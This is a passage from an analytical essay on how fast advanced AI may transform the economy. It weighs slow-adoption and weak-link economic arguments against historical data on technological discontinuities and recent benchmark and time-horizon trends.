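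Companies can now release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once, which makes adoption look faster than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on a given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect reorganising work around AI to be the slowest stage of adoption, and Narayanan says it has barely begun even in software. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise around electric power. Some changes also require many parties to act together. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the problems this causes are obvious.

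Narayanan uses software engineering to show why a very capable tool may save less work than people expect. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering software the engineer can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the same engineers could produce at most 50% more.

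Some of the time AI saves may also benefit nobody. AI makes it easier to file lawsuits, so defendants need more legal work to answer them. Narayanan and Kapoor think competition in law and scientific research often turns higher productivity into an arms race. In that case, heavy use of AI would do little to give people what they want from courts or science.

### Why more intelligence might not remove the limits

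Narayanan argues that self-improvement, general intelligence, superintelligence and economic transformation are separate kinds of progress and that none guarantees the others, although many people in AI expect the first to lead to the rest. An AI could redesign itself overnight, but a new drug might still need 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients. He also thinks many tasks resemble weather forecasting, where chaos rules out a precise forecast a year ahead however clever the forecaster is.

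He does think AI may soon make itself much faster and cheaper to run, because such gains are easy to check. He expects it to be much harder to replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI, and he says we don't know how to test for creativity. The self-improvement he expects is close to the narrow explosion that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, objects that human abilities are unlikely to be near any limit. Evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasts, so he sees no reason to think we forecast almost as well as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends mostly on learning and tools, and that AI is one of those tools. They expect trained teams with fairly simple software to forecast events such as elections nearly as well as the available evidence allows.

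This answer works only while people using AI do better than the AI would alone. Otherwise, better tools would no longer keep them competitive. The clinical trial is therefore a stronger example than the election forecast, because the trial delays a drug's release whether a person or an AI designed it.

### The slowest task sets the pace

Economists have a related argument that doesn't depend on slow institutions. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back production "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones notes that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but our productivity has not grown in proportion.

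How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between machine work and human work is 0.5, and machine work becomes 10% cheaper relative to human work, firms use only about 5% more of it per hour of human work, so machines take up a smaller share of their spending. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, the input that gets cheaper shrinks as a share of spending, and the scarce one increasingly limits total output.

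For an elasticity of 0.5, the arithmetic is the same as for average speed on a journey. Imagine a trip with 100 equal legs. If two legs take no time at all, the traveller's average speed rises by about 2%. If half the legs take no time, it doubles, and if 90 do, it rises tenfold. In the same way, if machines can do a share *s* of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and people do as much of the other tasks as before, output becomes

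1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so by this reasoning unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity *σ*. For any *σ* below 1, output is multiplied by (1 − s) to the power −σ/(1 − σ).

| Share of tasks automated perfectly | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
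| 2% | 0.7% more output | 2% more | 8% more |
| 50% | 26% more | 2 times as much | 16 times as much |
| 90% | 2.2 times as much | 10 times as much | 10,000 times as much |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, an unlimited supply of any one task would make output infinite. Infinite output from unlimited software seems absurd, which is a reason to think the elasticity is below 1. But we can't infer from this whether it is closer to 0.25 or 0.8 in an economy where AI does half the work.

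The formula also leaves out what happens to the people whose tasks machines take over. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, machines take over half the tasks, and the people who did them are just as good at the other half. If those people move to the remaining tasks, twice as much of that work gets done, and output rises fourfold instead of twofold. Few programmers could immediately become nurses, so the initial gain would be smaller. How quickly it grew would depend on retraining, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adaptation applies here too.

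### If AI takes over tasks quickly

Weak links delay growth more than they prevent it. With an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles each time the share of tasks that people must still do halves. Suppose AI takes over another 5% of all tasks every year. Leaving aside ordinary growth, output rises by about 5% in the first year and 11% in the eleventh. In the nineteenth year, when the automated share goes from 90% to 95%, output doubles. If AI takes over only 1% of all tasks a year, the first doubling takes 50 years.

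Jones therefore thinks that growth may well accelerate, but that the large gains will come only after AI has taken over "the vast majority of the weak links". The title of Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises Jones's medium-term view, though Jones also expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) attributes around half of past US economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Most of the gain came after machines had replaced workers, because the machines then improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people did. At three points a year, a machine that began as good as a worker would be about a third better than the worker after ten years and twice as good after 24. If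 AI follows this pattern, most of the gain from automating a task will come in the years after AI takes it over.

Their forecasts depend heavily on the speed of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from their paper in which AI leaves output just 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) calls even that too slow and predicts at least 30%, because its author expects automation earlier than Jones will consider. Much of this disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. Someone who expects that by 2035 could accept Jones's equations and still forecast explosive growth.

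### Acemoglu's estimate for the next ten years

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. The calculation has three steps:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that within ten years. Together these give 4.6%.
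2. AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by about 27%. Since labour is only part of the cost of production, total costs would fall by about 14%.
3. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4%, the more exact saving, gives 0.66%.

Each figure is open to challenge. The 23%, for instance, comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. Doubling the share of work affected, the share that is profitable and the cost saving would multiply the estimate by eight. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) applied the same method with other published figures and got a median of about 0.68 percentage points *a year*, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

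Multiplying a share of tasks by a saving is also a good approximation only for small changes. It gives the right answer for free software, but in the example with an elasticity of 0.5, it gives a 50% gain from perfectly automating half of all tasks, when output actually doubles. Acemoglu also left out faster scientific discovery, where many people expect AI to have its largest effect. His estimate is a reasonable warning against expecting too much from the AI of 2024, but we can learn very little from it about systems that could do most jobs.

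### Three ways around slow adoption

One reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. Narayanan's list of barriers includes connecting AI to existing systems and giving it the unwritten knowledge of professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Much of this is mental work that an AI could do, such as writing the code that links it to a hospital's old database, or interviewing experienced staff and recording what they know. A commenter at Second Thoughts argues that AI revenue is growing so fast that many businesses must already be integrating it quickly. But revenue is a fairly loose measure of integration, because a firm can spend heavily on AI without changing how it works.

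AI would help less where other people have to agree. Even if an AI drafts a licence application in seconds, the applicant still has to wait for the regulator to answer it. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists court cases, legal compliance, cultural adjustment and political opposition among the things that slow deployment, and criticizes people for dismissing them by appealing to "competitive pressures".

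New firms might also avoid the slow reorganisation that old ones need. A company that AI ran from the start would have no staff to retrain and no outdated software to replace. If it were much cheaper than its rivals, it could take customers from those that had not yet adapted. This could happen quickly in online services, where a new firm needs few permits and little equipment, but much more slowly in hospitals or power generation.

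Narayanan's answer to this is mainly political. He thinks a world where AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian even if the systems did what their designers intended, and he wants governments to prevent it. His argument gives a reason to prevent such firms but doesn't show that they would fail. He and Kapoor openly describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". Somebody could therefore agree with them about how slowly existing firms change and still expect a faster transition, because some governments may allow AI-run firms even if others ban them.

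AI research poses the most serious challenge to the case for slow adoption, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without finding a customer or asking a regulator. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory would grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, starting within a year or two. Even if that forecast is too high, most of the barriers in the later stages hardly apply inside these companies. Research may have its own slow tasks, but these differ from the reluctance to change that slows adoption in a hospital.

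Narayanan and Kapoor mostly reply that faster research wouldn't remove the barriers outside the laboratory. This is a much better reason to expect slow economic effects than to rule out an explosion in AI's abilities. They also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Harm could also arrive before the benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, write that an attacker doesn't need to go through slow organisational adoption. Jones makes a similar point, that breaking one weak link can damage the whole chain. A hacker who uses AI to shut down a payment system doesn't have to wait for banks to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan propose strengthening defences across society, which again depends on how quickly institutions can act.

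### What both sides accept

Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated each other on a podcast, Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), in June 2025. Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It uses "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top people, while being faster and cheaper. The two sides agree that:

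- Before strong AGI, AI will mostly behave like a normal technology. Automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only moderately, because other parts will become the bottleneck.
- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results won't be normal at all.
- AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
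- Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, and the world will look much the same at the start of that year as it did in 2025.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Both sides therefore accept a version of the weak-link argument for sub-general systems, but disagree about how long AI will remain sub-general. *AI 2027* forecasts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade, and that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Strong AGI could take up new tasks as readily as the people it replaced, so no task left to humans would slow it down for long. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any company can build such a system in a laboratory. They think it would need to learn from the real world over a long period, and expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

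Both sides expected most people to remain in work and firms to adopt AI fairly gradually until 2029, so ordinary-looking economic statistics in 2026 do little to favour either view. A sharp rise in the share of whole jobs that AI can do without supervision would be more informative, because the two sides disagree about how soon that will happen. They say they are working together on better measures.

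## How often past technologies jumped

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always comes first, a claim researchers can check against history. Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts collected historical records of ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives and much else to find out how often progress had suddenly jumped ahead of its trend. That frequency, the base rate, can serve as a first estimate of how likely AI progress is to jump, which can then be adjusted for whatever makes AI unusual.

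### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each technology it investigated, its researchers chose a measure, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and looked for historical data.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of how to calculate the size of a jump. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

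Deciding what the old trend was is the hard part. The researchers assumed a straight line or a steady exponential unless the data clearly had some other shape, and this choice can greatly change how large a jump appears. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Measured against an exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was about 400 years early. But the warships' growth rate had itself been rising, and against a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The researchers therefore also judged whether each jump clearly broke a well-established trend, and called those that did "robust".

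### Ten events worth a century each

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

| | Jumps of over 10 years | Jumps of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with at least one clear jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
| Total number of jumps | 88 | 39 |
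| Number of clear jumps | 20 | 14 |

One event can make several trends jump, and ten events produced all 14 clear jumps of more than a century's progress. Grace (2020) wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. AI Impacts had verified only around five examples when it called the base rate "extremely low" in its review of arguments about AI.

In any given year, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a clear jump of more than a century's progress, or about 1% per decade. But these jumps were so large that they accounted for 14% of all progress. A milestone picked at random along one of these trends therefore had roughly a one in seven chance of falling inside a large jump. The 14% figure is more useful for judging whether AI will reach a particular level of ability suddenly. AI may make as much progress in a few years as other technologies made in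 a century, and the yearly rate would then badly understate the chance of a jump along the way.

### Explosive power per kilogram

The atomic bomb is the clearest large jump. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. In 1945, the first atomic bombs reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT.

Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over 11 doublings, which would have required about 5,600 years at the old rate. Using more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Other ways of fitting the trend give more than 3,000 years.

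AI Impacts thinks the nuclear bomb's jump over TNT happened mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, not because the chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and a nuclear pile is about how quickly a single pile goes from inert to highly reactive. The bomb's lead over TNT therefore isn't evidence for his comparison.

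Atomic bombs brought no clear jump in cost-effectiveness. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 to make per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The comparison slightly favors TNT, since its price leaves out the casing and everything else in a conventional bomb.

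A commenter in the forum discussion *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that researchers can make any jump disappear by picking a convenient measure, and that the atomic bomb mattered because physics allows an explosive about a million times as energy-dense as chemical ones. The complaint is fair, because a single aircraft could now destroy a city, and a general planning air defences in 1945 would have cared about that far more than about dollars per ton. The saving also came soon afterwards. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* reports that atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing by 1950.

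### Penicillin and deaths from syphilis

Penicillin was a famous breakthrough, but it produced no large jump in progress against syphilis deaths, the measure people cared about most. AI Impacts examined the American death rate from syphilis between 1916 and 2015 and found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Many accounts credit penicillin with the steep fall in deaths around 1943, when American doctors began using it against syphilis. However, the largest departure from trend, worth about five years, came around 1940, two years before there was enough American-made penicillin to treat ten people.

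Penicillin was a huge improvement for patients. The older treatment, with arsenic and bismuth, took about a year and was often toxic. It cured over 90% of the people who completed it, but perhaps only a quarter did, so it may have cured fewer than one in four of those who started. Penicillin took about eight days, nearly everyone could finish it, and it cured around 85%. If the two cure rates are comparable, which AI Impacts did not verify, penicillin cured three to four times as large a share of those who began treatment.

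Still, the older syphilis treatment had been an enormous advance on mercury only a few decades earlier, so rapid progress was already the trend. A national campaign against the disease had also begun in 1938. New drugs take time to reach patients, so even a sudden improvement in treatment would have reduced deaths gradually. Similarly, AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the 1793 gin put output per worker about 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. But American cotton production was already growing fast and continued on much the same path.

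### What the large jumps had in common

The table lists the ten events and the most likely reasons for each, drawn mainly from Grace's account. If an event made several measures jump, the table gives only one of them.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
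| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's very ambitious project |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | New medium, useless until the cable reached the other side |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Same, after the first cable had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unusual military aim: frightening Parisians from 75 miles away |
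| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design and a very valuable crossing |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics and a huge project |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 | A missile must be very fast to get that far |
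| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | New class of materials |

Thresholds explain more of these events than new physics or new kinds of material, which explain only a couple. Aircraft were improving steadily and became faster than ocean liners well before 1919, but none could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. When one could, the transatlantic speed record jumped to about four times that of the fastest liner, because it reflected years of gains in aircraft speed all at once. Grace thinks somebody who watched the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way. A sudden jump in one measure can therefore be predictable to people who follow the right component.

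Several of the jumps came from very large single projects, though some of these accomplished little. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was a poor weapon. The atomic bomb was also a large project, but it involved a late discovery too. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that by the time governments understood the bomb was possible, it already justified an enormous investment, so nobody had the chance to develop it gradually.

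Large jumps were also more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged two jumps of over a century, counting the doubtful ones, while the other 22 averaged about 0.3. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its main job, and none of them had a jump that large. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that this is because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and there are usually plenty of small ones to find. For AI, this makes a jump on one narrow test more likely than a jump in overall usefulness.

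### The doubling test and the ancient economy

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the four-to-one ratio in Christiano's doubling test to all of economic history. The question was whether, each time output doubled in some number of years, it had already doubled in four times as many years or fewer.

Nearly always, it had. The Industrial Revolution, for all its speed, passes as slow. AI Impacts found two exceptions:

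- Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Output probably also broke the rule when it doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. No record exists of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years.

The period after 1300 was nearly a third case. Output doubled in 300 years after not doubling in the previous 1,200, but the period doesn't count because output had doubled within 1,200 years at an earlier point.

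The evidence for the exceptions is weak. AI Impacts took its figures from Wikipedia, which relied mostly on one economist's estimates going back to one million BC. The doubling before 4000 BC took six times as long as the one after it. The threshold is four times, so a moderate error in the estimates could remove that exception. The other exception depends on extrapolation. At the latest known growth rate, output would have taken about 45,000 years to double, so AI Impacts inferred that it had not doubled within 24,000 years. AI Impacts also warned in May 2020 that its supporting spreadsheet was temporarily wrong.

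Even so, if the estimates are roughly right, a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition would have a precedent in the agricultural revolution, one of Karnofsky's two yardsticks for transformative AI. With only two cases, though, we can infer at most that neither kind of takeoff should be dismissed on historical grounds.

### From past technologies to AI

The 14% should first be adjusted downwards, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It calls its results a loose upper bound for similar technologies. If trends that nobody expected to jump made half as much of their progress in large jumps, for example, the figure for them would be 7%, but nobody has measured the difference. AI Impacts also followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps in them, but this probably matters less than how it chose the trends.

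The adjustment for a technology's early years goes in the opposite direction. The method needs at least two earlier data points, so it can't count a technology's first appearance as a jump. AI Impacts' record of flight speeds begins in 1903, the year of the Wright brothers' first flight, and contains no jump until 1956. *Added techprior database* (Sempere 2020), a list of technologies coded by hand for jumps, counts the Wright brothers as a big jump. If the first general AI system is the start of a new technology, AI Impacts' numbers may leave out the kind of event people worry about.

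But Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, finds that the first version of a technology often has very little practical value and that improvement afterwards is very quick. AI Impacts adds that if a new invention were immediately important, some broader measure that people already tracked, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, would jump too. Early-stage jumps are therefore a good reason to expect fast progress after a new kind of AI appears, but only a slight reason to think its first version is more likely to transform the world.

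AI might also belong with the technologies more prone to jumps. In trends that had at least one clear jump of over a century, such jumps made up 38% of progress, so someone convinced that AI is like explosives or superconductors could start from 38% instead of 14%. The lower figure suits today's well-funded methods better, while the higher one suits an undiscovered algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects, which would already be very valuable when somebody found it, as the bomb was. The lack of large jumps in the six performance trends is only weak evidence for the lower figure, because even if 39% of such trends contained one, a sample of six would have none about 5% of the time.

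Counting in years also makes jumps in fast-moving fields look small. Explosives had improved so slowly that the atomic bomb's roughly 2,000-fold leap was worth thousands of years of earlier progress. If language models keep becoming about three times as efficient to train each year, a 2,000-fold gain will take about seven years. AI could therefore leap by the same factor as the atomic bomb without reaching AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. We can infer little from the rarity of hundred-year jumps about how often fast-moving fields make five-year ones, and a five-year jump in AI could still be alarming.

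The same data support rapid acceleration more than a single leap. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After 1945, for example, the best explosives improved by another factor of about a thousand in 15 years. Land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and 164 a year after them, though no single record was far ahead of the overall trend.

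Acceleration can also stop abruptly. By the 1860s, the curve that best fitted the size of British warships reached infinity within the decade. The equations for a software intelligence explosion behave much like that curve. Instead, growth in ship size seems to have stalled, and on many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

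## Whether AI progress has been smooth so far

AI Impacts took its base rates from ships, bridges and explosives, but AI now has a short record of its own. The best models' combined scores across many tests have risen fairly steadily, with one clear speed-up in 2024. Scores on individual tests, however, have often gone from almost zero to nearly full marks in about a year. People who disagree about whether AI progress has been smooth or sudden are often looking at different measurements.

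### Smooth losses and sudden abilities

The smoothest curves in AI are scaling laws, which relate how well a language model predicts text to the resources that go into training it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls as a power of the computing power *C* that its developers spend on training:

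loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much cuts it by about 29%. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

These laws relate a model's performance to computing power, not to time. If a company suddenly trained a model with a thousand times its previous computing power, the loss would drop abruptly but still lie exactly on the curve.

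Gwern pointed out with GPT-3 that loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that small models failed almost completely and models above a certain size could suddenly do. They called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

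Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the leaps resulted from how the tests were scored. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases involved one of two metrics that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Such metrics can make steady improvement look like a leap. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right, raising that chance from 80% to 95% raises its chance of getting the whole answer right from about 11% to about 60%.

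| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves by about ten points in every row, but if only fully correct answers count, its score barely changes at first and then jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic, the scores improved smoothly. They also made image-recognition models appear to improve suddenly by switching to an all-or-nothing metric.

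This is a good reason to think that many sudden abilities are predictable, but it doesn't make their consequences gradual. An accountant can't use sums with one digit in ten wrong, so a model can become useful to them suddenly even if its per-digit accuracy improves steadily. Someone tracking that accuracy could see the change coming, but it is hard to know which underlying measure to track.

### One bend in the overall trend

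Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, soon become too easy, so no single one covers the whole period. Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), much as examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the framework behind the index, equates an average year's progress with the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

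Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Two straight lines that meet in April 2024 fit the records better than one. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before April 2024 and 15.5 points per year afterwards. These estimates are very uncertain because there are so few records. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential, so the speed-up might have been gradual.

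A later report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve, including an exponential, to four measures of AI ability and judged each curve by how well it predicted the performance of later models not used in the fit. On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

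The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused on that setting in recent training. The measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend might not show up.

With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates the two slopes at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a new record of 174. That is above the trend value of 168 for that week and at the top of the 90% prediction interval, which ran from 164.5 to 174. They call the result notable but "just one data point". Epoch AI had also just changed its scoring method, which moved the scores of strong models by about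 one point on average.

### Time horizons longer than the tests

The other long series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time the tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's original series, the horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, five minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

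METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revised estimates of January 2026, they had begun to grow about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power and its use of computing power could no longer grow much faster than the total. Growth doesn't appear to have slowed yet. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November.

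The January revision changed the picture only a little. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. But those margins were already very wide, ranging from under two hours to over 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

By mid-2026 the tasks were nearly too easy for the best models. METR warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Suppose a model solves 16 of the 20 longest tasks, which take 16 hours each. On a typical curve, where the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, the model's horizon is 64 hours. One more success raises the estimate to 91 hours, so a single lucky run can look like months of progress. With a flatter curve, the original 16 successes could imply a horizon of 160 hours.

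Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Astra's task length is three doublings above Claude Opus 4.5's. At the current pace that increase should have taken 11 months, and it took a little over nine. The two estimates use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a large jump.

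### How many months ahead

AI Impacts' method can measure the largest steps in these series. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on the same day in September 2024. o1-preview scored 135.8, beating the previous record of 130.0 by 5.8 points. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, that gain would have taken a little over eight months. Nearly three months had passed since the last record, so o1-preview was about five and a half months ahead of trend. The table compares it with o1-mini and the two latest records, for which the earlier rate is 14 points a year.

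| Model | Gain over previous record | Time the gain would have taken | Time since previous record | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 5.8 points | 8.3 months | 2.8 months | 5.5 months |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 6.6 points | 9.6 months | 2.8 months | 7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6.5 points | 5.6 months | 2.8 months | 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 5 points | 4.3 months | 2.2 months | 2 months |

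Astra gained about as many points as o1-mini, but its jump equals less than half as many months of progress because the trend had become steeper. These figures are also rough, since o1-preview's jump could be anything from almost zero to about 11 months within the 90% interval for its score. OpenAI's o1 added another 6 points in December 2024, so the record was about a year ahead of the old trend within half a year. You could call that one jump or the start of a steeper trend, and the choice is partly a matter of taste.

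A jump on one measure may be missing from another. On METR's original estimates, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes, against 19 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier. That is a quarter of a doubling, slightly less than the seven-month trend would give. GPT-4 is the reverse case. On the ECI it gained 7.2 points on GPT-3.5 in a year, which is no jump. But its time horizon was nine times as long, worth about 22 months at the seven-month pace, so it was some ten months ahead. (METR tested a later version of GPT-3.5, which makes this comparison looser.)

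The largest recent jump is on a narrower measure, the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast that this time horizon would exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. If 30 minutes is right, Astra arrived more than three years early. The estimate is very uncertain because Astra solves nearly all the test's tasks, but even the lower limit of 8 minutes would be over a year early. On the ECI, the same model was only three months ahead. This fits AI Impacts' finding that single features jump more often than overall performance.

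None of this comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it hardly could. A ten-year jump in 2024 would have needed 83 points, about the distance between StableLM-7B, a very weak model from April 2023, and GPT-4.5. At the present rate of progress, it would need 140 points. Measuring such a jump would also mean extending a trend of two or three years over ten years, which is longer than the whole series. A one-year threshold is more useful for AI. No single record on the ECI since 2023 has clearly passed it, though o1-preview and o1-mini may have come close.

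### Single tests that fill up in months

Progress on individual benchmarks looks much less smooth. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 30.2% in July, by Claude Opus 5, and 62.7% in early September, by GPT-6 Astra. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch AI corrected and shortened the set in between.

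These rises are steep partly because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. In the statistical model that Epoch AI uses for its mathematics index, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

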